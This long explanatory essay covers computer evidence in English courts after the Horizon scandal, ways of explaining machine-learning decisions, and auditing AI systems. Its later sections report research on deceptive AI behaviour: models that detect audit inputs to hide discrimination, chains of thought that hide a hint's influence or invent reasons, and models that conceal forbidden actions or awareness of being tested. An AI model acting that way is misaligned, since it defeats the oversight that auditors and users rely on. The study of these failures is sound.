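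Nobody at the time knew the real rates, and a single sub-postmaster had no way to estimate them, while the Post Office was much better placed to do so. If an organisation with 10 unexplained shortfalls a year installs new software and then has 30, the increase is evidence against the software, because honest people across the country are unlikely to have all begun stealing in the same year. Many sub-postmasters recall the Post Office telling them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, which was false and kept from them the most useful fact they could have had.

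### Ways to change the rule

The most familiar proposal is certification, under which anyone relying on computer evidence must first show that the computer was working. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that in February 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. The legal charity JUSTICE supported conditions of this kind in its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) and considers them more important now that AI and faked recordings are reaching the courts.

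The history of section 69 is not encouraging, however. *Shephard* allowed a witness to vouch for a computer that she did not understand. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords about a Northumberland postmistress, prosecuted by the Post Office in 1998 while section 69 was in force, who had just learned that her conviction had been overturned. Section 69 was also in force when courts convicted sub-postmasters on evidence from Capture, an accounting program that preceded Horizon. Long after the repeal, Fujitsu employees were still signing witness statements that Horizon had been operating properly, in almost the same words as the old test.

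Compulsory disclosure would give the defence evidence it could use. The owner of a system might have to hand over its list of known faults, its record of changes and the number of similar complaints from other users. In the calculation above, a defendant who learned that 29 other branches had unexplained shortfalls that year would have a far better argument than one who could only dispute a certificate. Disclosure costs money, and defendants need help to use it. The experts who advised the Ministry of Justice said that both sides in criminal cases need more resources for it. Disclosure also cannot reveal faults that the owner never recorded.

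A reversed burden would make the party relying on a computer prove that it was reliable once the other side disputed it. Chakrabarti's second proposal, in March 2026, took roughly this form. According to the March transcript, Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the proposal would have removed the presumption and let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

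Ministers in successive governments, from both main parties, have warned that such changes would delay trials if prosecutors had to prove that each device worked. Almost every prosecution now involves some computer evidence. The objection is strong against restoring section 69 as it stood, because the government thinks it could now apply to every text message and email, but it is weaker against the March proposal. Under that proposal, if a prosecutor shows that a driver sent a text message at 9.14, and the driver agrees, nobody has to prove anything about the phone. Arbuthnot added that, according to a letter from the minister, France, Germany and India all have stricter requirements than England, and their courts still function. But a brief summary of foreign law doesn't show how strictly judges there apply it, as section 69 itself illustrates.

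The March proposal also has a gap, because a judge would have to decide whether a challenge was reasonable, and a sub-postmaster without Fujitsu's records might have only her word to offer. Baroness Kidron, who supported the change, asked how someone facing a computer error could make a case without proper access to the system. A reversed burden would therefore work best if defendants could also get disclosure without first identifying the fault.

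The government has suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as photographs and messages. That would exclude most routine cases. But the distinction is unclear, because the proposed exclusions also include breathalyser readouts and reports on the contents of mobile phones. Software calculates breathalyser readings and interprets data to produce phone reports, so both can contain software errors.

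### The law in December 2026

In a call for evidence that ran from January to April 2025, the government asked whether the presumption was fit for purpose and how difficult it was to rebut. It included AI and algorithms in the proposed scope of reform. By the February debate, ten months after the call closed, the government had still not decided what to do. The minister, Baroness Levitt, said that officials were studying the responses and that she wanted to avoid unintended consequences. Another minister, Lord Stockwood, hinted at change when he said that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

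Chakrabarti withdrew both her amendments, and the bill became law without them. After meeting Levitt, Arbuthnot said she seemed determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed computer evidence soon afterwards. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked correctly. The committee approved a narrower draft, which ministers were to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debates.

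That draft would promote compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 on hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. The first section covers business records. The second applies when a machine's output depends on information a person supplied, and requires proof that the information was accurate. Better compliance would help a defendant if a clerk had typed in the wrong amount, but would do little if the software had counted the defendant's correct entries twice. The second section also expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set.

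The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the part on hearsay. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record its view that it could not determine when expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also a common-law rule, so rules of this kind may not be able to abolish it. It therefore appears to remain in force in December 2026, almost two years after the government asked whether it should.

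The Post Office is still defending older convictions. It opposed the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal, even though the government had agreed to compensate Capture's victims. Flinders (2026) reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that an influential group told the Post Office in June that there was a "clear case" that these convictions were unsafe.

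### Working properly and still wrong

Everyone in the Horizon cases could at least agree that, for Horizon, working properly meant adding up the transactions correctly. The presumption and section 69 both depend on the idea of a computer working properly, since the presumption assumes it and section 69 required proof of it.

A learned model, which has no specification of that kind, can operate properly and still give the wrong answer. Suppose the Post Office replaced its investigators with a model that flags 99% of thieves and only 0.5% of honest sub-postmasters. Among 10,000 branches with 10 thieves, it will flag about 10 guilty people and 50 innocent ones, so about one in six of the people it flags is guilty. The model is performing exactly as its developers measured, so there is no bug to find, and the log for an innocent person it flags looks the same as the log for a guilty one.

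Her lawyer could not rebut the presumption by showing a malfunction, because none occurred. The prosecution could also have easily satisfied section 69 by proving that the computer ran normally. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the call for evidence, considers both rules outdated for AI systems that output probabilities. The justice system already uses these systems for purposes such as identifying suspects.

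Running the model again may not help the defence, because the vendor may have retrained it since the accusation. Automation bias could also lead jurors to accept the score without examining the rest of the evidence.

Under a rule suited to learned models, a court would ask how often the system is wrong about cases like the one before it. American judges have drafted something close to this. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes a proposed Rule 707 for federal courts, which covers AI output that a party presents without an expert witness. At present, a technician who only pressed the button might introduce such output, much as the store detective did in *Shephard*. Under the draft, the party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the facts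 of the case. The party would normally need an expert to explain how the system had produced the evidence reliably, and would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

Some commenters on an earlier version wanted to require an expert every time. Others said that unbiased tests of a system's accuracy could establish its reliability without one. The revised draft allows such proof only in exceptional circumstances. That may be too restrictive for a model whose developers cannot explain its individual answers but have tested it on thousands of similar cases. The committee decided in May 2026 to study the rule further instead of recommending it.

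## What can be learned by opening up a machine-learning system

Seema Misra's expert needed Fujitsu's records of known faults and remote changes to defend her properly. If the evidence against her had come from a machine-learning model, it would have been less obvious what he should ask for. An organisation could disclose the model's source code, the data it learned from, its weights (the fitted numbers that determine its behaviour), the documents its developers wrote, or an explanation of one decision. An expert can learn something from each of these, but often not why the model produced its result for a particular person.

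### Code, data, weights and documents

The source code of a points-based scorecard contains the lender's whole rule, including the points and the cut-off, so anyone who can read it can predict how the lender will treat an applicant.

The code of a neural network contains instructions for multiplying and adding, but not the numbers to multiply by. A network cut down to a single step with two inputs might have this code:

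score = w₁ × income + w₂ × postcode rating

A separate file supplies the weights w₁ and w₂. If w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, the lender ignores where people live, and if the values are swapped, it considers only where they live. The code is the same either way, so the lender could publish every line without revealing which policy it follows. A real network repeats this step through many layers, with a simple non-linear function between them, and may have a billion weights. After training on different data, nearly the same program could predict the next word of a novel.

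The code does show which facts the system takes in, and sometimes that is what people most need to know. American courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), its score does not depend on how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to take the seriousness of the charge into account themselves, but many may not know that the score leaves it out. They could learn this from a one-page list of inputs.

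An expert with the training data can see what the labels measure and who is missing, such as the applicants a bank refused, but cannot tell from the data which patterns the model picked up. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", printed on some of the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's anatomy. Someone studying the images might notice that the word was correlated with disease, but would have to examine the model to find out that it relied on the word.

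With the weights and the code that runs them, an auditor has a working copy of the model. She can try any input as often as she likes, without the company seeing which cases she is testing, and can follow every step of the calculation. If she has the version of the model that refused an applicant, and that applicant's exact data, she can reproduce the refusal. But she still has no statement of the rule that the model's billion numbers amount to.

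Documents are the easiest of these things to read. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll says they should explain who decided what the system should do, which alternatives those people considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that the system meets its requirements in practice. He considers disclosure of source code neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system, partly because there are mathematical limits to what analysing a program can reveal. However, documents record what the developers intended and thought to check, so those for the X-ray network would probably not have mentioned that it read the word "portable".

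### Dividing the credit between factors

Someone refused a loan normally wants to know which facts counted against her, or how much each one counted. When a model combines facts, there may be no single answer.

Take a model that gives an applicant it knows nothing about a 0.5 probability of repaying. Once it has her income, the figure is 0.6. If it has only her postcode, the figure is 0.7, and with both it is 0.9. Income therefore adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after the postcode. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members by averaging each member's contribution over every order in which they could have joined. Explanation software now applies the same method to the factors in a model:

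φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for factor *i*, *n* is the number of factors, and v(S) is the model's output given only the factors in the set S. The sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. With two factors, it is always one half.

| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
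|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Postcode first | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The two credits add up to 0.4, the whole distance from 0.5 to 0.9. This is an advantage because it leaves no part of the score unexplained. But very different models can produce the same credits. A second model might give 0.65 for income alone, 0.75 for postcode alone and 0.9 for both, and the Shapley values would again be 0.15 and 0.25. If the lender requires 0.62, someone with this income and an unknown postcode fails under the first model and passes under the second, so an applicant cannot tell from the credits what would happen if her circumstances changed.

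Testing "income alone" is also difficult in practice because most models cannot run with an input missing. The software therefore fills in missing inputs, such as the postcode, with values from other applicants. This may produce unrealistic combinations, such as a 19-year-old with a retirement pension. If the software is restricted to plausible combinations, it can attribute influence to a factor that the model never uses, because that factor is correlated with one the model does use.

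Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake of this kind in its investigation of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS might have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. The distinction matters to someone trying to repair the system, but it doesn't help a defendant wrongly rated as dangerous.

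Software that explains a model's decisions by testing it on artificial cases can be deceived. In 2020 Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but detected the artificial cases and decided those by a harmless factor. The software then attributed the models' decisions to that factor. An auditor who had only the explanations would have passed these models, whereas one with the weights could have run them on real cases.

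Few applicants could understand a table of credits, so a company may have a language model turn it into prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested how well this works. Every model copied at least 90% of the applicants' details correctly, but some got their meaning wrong. In one set of personnel data, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently reflecting an assumption that employers want more experience. When nothing in the material seemed to support a refusal, the explanations sometimes included an invented reason. Larger models made far fewer of these mistakes.

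### The smallest change that would alter the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a different kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The applicant learns what would have had to be different for her to get the loan. In symbols, if *x* is her application and *f* is the model, the lender looks for the application *x′* that minimises

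d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approve

where *d* measures how far apart two applications are. For the woman refused on the scorecard, *x′* could be the same application with less than 26% of her revolving credit drawn. The lender can find such a change by trying altered applications on the model, without revealing its code or weights.

A counterfactual found this way is faithful in the sense that anyone with access to the model can check it in one run. It is also very narrow, because the applicant learns one way past the cut-off but not the rest of the rule or whether the rule is reasonable. The result also depends on how the lender measures distance. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person. Owing $1,000 less might take one applicant a week and another several years. The bank may also have retrained its model by the time either applies again.

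Still, a counterfactual identifies what would have to change to reverse a decision, which a list of true reasons may not do. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above $100,000 and owns a suitable home, and either fact rules it out. A language model, shown the rules and the refusal, correctly explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the right regulation. But if the family spends down its assets and reapplies, the agency will still refuse it because of the home.

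When a decision has several reasons, each sufficient on its own, changing the facts that an explanation cites can generally reverse the decision only if those facts include something from every reason. In six of the seven rule systems Arunkumar V examined, citing one correct reason was almost never enough when there were several. He then collected explanations from 20 language models. In cases with several reasons, 37% of the explanations that fully stated a true reason would have left the person refused even after changing the facts cited. The strongest models gave workable explanations in 92% to 99% of these cases, but most of the reasoning models he ran fell below 80% when there were four or more independent reasons.

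When language models explained written rules that they had in front of them, checking whether their stated reasons were correct did no better than chance at finding the explanations that would fail. Asking a strong model whether acting on the explanation would work did find them. Explaining written rules should be easier than explaining a neural network.

Language models have trouble predicting how their own decisions would change if the facts were different. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make simple predictions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, and then to change the details so that they would predict the opposite. On the income data, 97% of these changes reversed the model's prediction when tested, but many were far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked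 for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, only 36% of the changes succeeded.

A second task, about house prices, shows most clearly why the success rate was high. When OpenAI's o3 had to change a house it had valued below $1.5 million into one it would value above that, in 46% of cases it proposed the largest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of rooms and floors. That will certainly raise the valuation, but it doesn't show at what point the model's answer changes. The models in this study are now well out of date, but a bank still has little reason to ask a model to guess the effect of a change when it can run the altered application through the model.

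### A language model's stated reasons

A language model can also explain itself in words. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and a loan officer can ask for reasons afterwards. The model generates both in the same way as any other text, so neither is necessarily an accurate record of how it reached its decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) divides unfaithful explanations into incomplete ones, which omit something that influenced the answer, and unsound ones, which cite something that did not.

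To test whether a model's stated reasoning is incomplete, researchers usually plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favoured option B. Whenever the hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. For hints about the user's opinion, it was 53.9% overall, which is worrying because chatbots readily agree with people.

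The figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, since three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart. They also depend on whether one examines the models' reasoning or only their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the final answers shown to users in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the result. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in another 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have learned of the hint's influence about a third of the time. A company that discloses a model's answers but not its reasoning therefore withholds most of the evidence, even if the reasoning is imperfect.

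Planted hints are artificial, and the better models become, the less often such tricks will work on them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and give its reasons. An observer then predicts its verdict on a similar patient, once without having seen the reasons and once with them. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasons deliver:

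(accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If seeing the model's reasons raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The observers were language models, so people might gain more or less. A model's own reasons helped more than reasons written by another model that had made the same decision, which is some evidence that they contain information about the model itself and not just a plausible story about the case.

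However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, and its explanation cited a principle against actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Such cases did not usually involve sex or race. In the income task, explanations misled most often when a person's education or occupation changed, which suggests that the cause was difficulty in describing complicated judgments rather than hidden prejudice.

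Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested stated reasons directly by removing the objection. One model rejected a film as the answer to a question, giving the reason that its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death, the model chose that film. In one run with three small models, supplying the missing fact changed choices more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not statistically significant with other models or with more options. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the supposedly missing fact was already there.

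A regulator studying thousands of loan decisions could learn something about a model from its stated reasons, even if some of them are misleading, but a single applicant can't tell whether the reason she was given is one of those. If the lender lets her or her adviser rerun the application with the cited fact changed, she can at least find out whether that fact affected the decision.

### Looking inside the network

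Interpretability researchers try to examine the calculation that produces a system's output, rather than rely on the reasons stated for it. As a network processes a sentence, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, and anyone with the weights can record them. Until recently, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to break whole networks into understandable parts and describe how those parts together produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

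One reason is that a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult to produce. The team also needs answers sooner, because models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Smith and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

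*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates a language model's activations into English. One copy of the model turns a list of activations into a description. A second copy has to reconstruct the activations from that description alone, so it cannot restore anything important that the description leaves out. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods supported these findings.

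The training rewards descriptions that help with the reconstruction, whether or not they are true. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continued, the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but also included more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the tool could help an auditor notice, for example, that a model had silently made something up. Every test result improved early in training, and some got worse later. Both papers propose ways to reduce the false claims. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools of this kind, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

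Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, used to be pessimistic about fully understanding neural networks but is now more optimistic. One reason for his pessimism was a famous neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cats and cars, which researchers took as a sign that networks mix unrelated things arbitrarily. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that they misread such cases. The neuron was responding to a V shape shared by cats' faces and the fronts of cars. From a preliminary look at one modern language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function (counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately) and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

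Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and other researchers have been blunter. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes Chris Potts of Stanford as calling it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. The two percentages are less contradictory than they look, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them together produce an answer.

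### Should some decisions be left to models that people can read?

Rudin would avoid most of these difficulties by not using unreadable models for high-stakes decisions. She objects to explaining them afterwards partly on logical grounds. If an explanation matched the model in every case, the lender could use the explanation instead. Because it does not, it is wrong about some decisions (one in ten if it agrees with the model 90% of the time), and the person reading it does not know which.

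She also denies that lenders and courts have to give up much accuracy. A computer can search for a short list of rules by minimising

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. On records from Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules. They predict another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. On those records, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, roughly 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms that ask only for age, sex and previous offences.

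The three rules are not obviously fair. They treat young men more harshly than young women with the same record, and they predict arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. But a defence lawyer can quickly see both problems and argue about them, which she could not do with COMPAS.

The comparison works because the facts in a criminal record are few and already meaningful. Rudin accepts that deep networks are much more accurate at interpreting images, although she thinks researchers can make even those more readable. Nubank's transformer gained its advantage from raw transactions, where nobody had picked out the meaningful facts beforehand. Nobody has a three-rule model that can diagnose the hard cases on which MAI-DxO scored 83%. Rudin's main proposal allows for such cases, because it would ban an unreadable model only where a readable one performs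 equally well. The ban would therefore cover fewer and fewer tasks if strong AI keeps improving faster than readable models.

Her weaker proposal, which may last longer, would require anyone introducing an unreadable model to report how accurate a readable one would have been. A hospital might well accept an unreadable model that finds twice as many rare diseases, but a court might not accept one that improves arrest predictions by half a percentage point.

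Kroll argues that any system can be understood in the way that matters. Somebody chose to use it for a purpose and decided that it was good enough, and that person can be made to show why. Outsiders can also compare its inputs with its outputs and results. He imagines a credit model that has learned that well-dressed people tend to repay. People can see that good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy without tracing the model's calculation. Competent developers would find and reject such a model during testing, and Kroll calls it malpractice if they did not look.

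This moves the blame to the right place, because a bank that buys a general-purpose language model may know little about how the developer built it, but it still decided to use the model for lending and should have evidence for that decision. Kroll's approach does less for the individual. He doubts that a right to an explanation of each decision is much of a remedy, because it does not reveal unfair treatment of whole groups and often gives the recipient little understanding. But a bank with excellent documents and tests can still refuse a woman a loan because someone recorded her debts wrongly. She needs to know what information about her the system used, even if she learns nothing about how it works.

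In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2018) ask why machines should have to explain their decisions better than people do. They point out that nobody demands a scan of a judge's brain. A judge gives reasons by citing facts, aims and principles, and those reasons may omit biases the judge is unaware of. They argue that if such reasons are enough for a prison sentence, a machine should have to give reasons of the same practical kind, not an account of its inner workings.

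Critics often compare machines with an ideal decider instead of a real one. Few people would do well in Young's test if a colleague's opinion had swayed them. But there are grounds for asking more of machines in some respects. A shared model can apply the same quirk to everyone in the country, while one judge's quirk affects only the cases in that judge's court. Machines are also much easier to check. An auditor can change the defendant's race and rerun a model thousands of times in an afternoon, but nobody can make a judge forget a case and decide it afresh. When machines can easily meet a stricter standard, people's inability to meet it is a weak reason to drop it.

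### What openness costs

People may change their behaviour to suit a rule once they know it. Rudin replies that this is desirable if the system is well designed, because someone who improves her credit score should have become a safer borrower. That is true if she starts paying bills on time. But in Kroll's example of well-dressed applicants, others could start dressing well without becoming safer borrowers, and the pattern would soon stop predicting anything. Learned models pick up many patterns that applicants can imitate in this way. Fraud detection is harder still, because a criminal who knows exactly which transactions trigger an alarm can avoid them and keep committing fraud. A published rule therefore needs to use factors that applicants can change only by changing what the lender cares about.

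Disclosing training data can expose the people in it. Removing their names may not help much, since a date of birth, a postcode and a few purchases can be enough to identify someone. Disclosing a model's weights carries some of the same risk. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered passages of training text from a language model, including people's names and telephone numbers. Because of these risks, a bank might reasonably let an auditor examine its loan records on site but refuse to publish them.

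Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Experts wrote COMPAS by hand, and Rudin believes, judging from its documentation, that people could understand it if its owner published it. If she is right, COMPAS is opaque because of a business decision, not its mathematics. She admits that a company charging for each prediction could lose its income if customers could copy the rule onto an index card, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that then become public. That might work for a list of three rules, but it is harder to imagine for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, because releasing the weights would give competitors the whole product.

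All three drawbacks are much smaller if the owner discloses to a few people instead of everyone. An inspector bound to secrecy can run the model and read the design documents without helping fraudsters or competitors. But the public has to trust her findings, and she can't interpret a billion weights any better than anyone else can.

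## How a functional audit tests what a system does

An inspector who cannot interpret a model's billion weights can still find out what it does by sending it cases and comparing its decisions with a standard. Medicine has often relied on this kind of evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone could explain how it worked, because they could see that it relieved pain.

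### From a vague claim to a report

Suppose an employer uses a model to decide which applicants get an interview, and the vendor says the model treats men and women equally. That claim is too vague to test. It might mean that the model passes the same share of men and women, that its answer never changes when only the applicant's sex does, or that the men and women it passes do equally well in the job. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others, so the auditor has to choose a standard before testing the model.

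Next she needs access to the version of the system the employer uses, with the employer's settings, because results from a demonstration copy may not apply to it. Then she invents test cases or takes a sample of real ones. The cases should resemble the people who will apply and include enough members of small groups to support useful conclusions about those groups. She runs the cases, more than once if the model's answers vary, and saves every input and output so that someone else can repeat the analysis.

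Finally, the auditor calculates a measure and compares it with a threshold. She should fix both before she sees the results. Otherwise she could calculate ten measures and report the one that suits her client. Her report should give the version, the dates, the number of cases, the failures and anything important she did not test. It should also describe her access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditor's access and methods.

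### Comparing selection rates

Suppose the model passed 60 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men. The selection rates are 30% and 50%, and the usual measure divides the lower by the higher:

selection-rate ratio = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

Under a guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 (four-fifths) generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The women's rate would have to be at least 40% to meet that threshold. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited, and the audits must report ratios of this kind.

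The ratio does not reflect the number of applicants. If the model passed 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, the ratio would again be 0.6, but passing one more woman and one fewer man would make the rates equal. With 200 of each, the gap of 20 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 29, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. A model that passes 90% of women and 99% of men has a pass-rate ratio of 0.91, which looks acceptable, but it rejects women ten times as often as men. The auditor should also compare rejection rates when nearly everyone passes and a rejection does serious harm, as with a fraud check on a bank account.

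A low ratio does not show that the model used applicants' sex, because the women who applied might have had less experience. The auditor needs a different kind of test to find out whether it did.

### Past decisions, paired applications and test accounts

An auditor who analyses past decisions has data on real applicants and can sometimes check what happened to them later. But real men and women differ in many ways besides sex, and she can adjust only for the differences recorded. The records also omit some outcomes she needs, such as how well rejected applicants would have done.

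Paired applications remove the first problem. The auditor submits two applications identical except for one trait. Suppose she sends 1,000 pairs, each with one man and one woman. The model passes both applicants in 380 pairs and rejects both in 560. In 40 pairs it passes only the man, and in 20 only the woman. The selection rates are 42% for men and 40% for women, so the ratio is 0.95, well above the four-fifths threshold. But the paired test still detects an effect. If sex made no difference, the 60 pairs with different answers should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 less than 2% of the time.

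Some of those 60 differences may be random, since a language model can give different answers to the same application. The auditor can measure how often this happens by submitting exact copies.

A paired test detects only the influence of the trait the auditor changes. Suppose the model marks applicants down for career breaks, and more women than men have taken one. The test will miss this effect because both applicants in each pair have the same career history. An analysis of past decisions would show the lower pass rate for women but might not identify the cause, so the two designs work best together.

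*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the same principle in a large audit of language models. The researchers assigned each applicant's sex and race at random, then had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, but gave black men lower scores than others with comparable qualifications. The researchers estimated that, with a cut-off score for hiring, these biases could change similar candidates' chances of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

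Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the identities affected the scores. An audit of race alone could have missed part of the pattern, because it would have averaged black men with black women. The models are now out of date, and an employer's own instructions might have changed the results, so the figures don't show how a hiring tool on sale in December 2026 would behave. The same method can still be used to test such a tool, but it needs large samples. If half of all applicants pass, an auditor comparing two separate groups needs roughly 10,000 applications in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2 points. Few employers have that many real applicants for one post, but a model can score that many invented CVs quickly.

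Some systems respond to what a person does over weeks, as when a website chooses which job advertisements to show. Auditors test these systems by creating accounts with different profiles and having them behave alike. In 2015 the researchers Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta simulated job seekers this way. Google showed an advertisement for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000 to the male accounts 1,852 times and to the female accounts 318 times. From outside the system, the researchers could not tell whether Google's software, the advertiser's choices or rival advertisers' bids had caused the difference.

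### When an auditor finds no failures

A failure may be so rare that an auditor never sees it. If a system fails in a share π of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − π)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, set this chance equal to a chosen error level and solve for π. With a level of 5%, the result is

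95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3/n approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 clean tests, the exact bound is 2.95%, and 3/n gives 3%. If the true failure rate were above the exact bound, fewer than 1 in 20 sets of 100 tests would come out clean. The true rate may be zero, but 100 clean tests cannot establish that. An auditor needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to put the rate below 1 in 10,000.

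The bound assumes independent tests, so a hundred slightly reworded copies of one question count as far fewer than a hundred tests. It also assumes that the reviewers would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from the absence of harm. If the reviewers catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

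### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah is running a test of this kind on real patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state had authorised the company Nolla Health to let its AI write initial prescriptions for acne. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). The system chooses from preapproved treatments using facial images and clinical data. It does not prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne.

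Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. For the first 100 patients, they approve every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review only samples. ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly sampling, while ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, reports a review of 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

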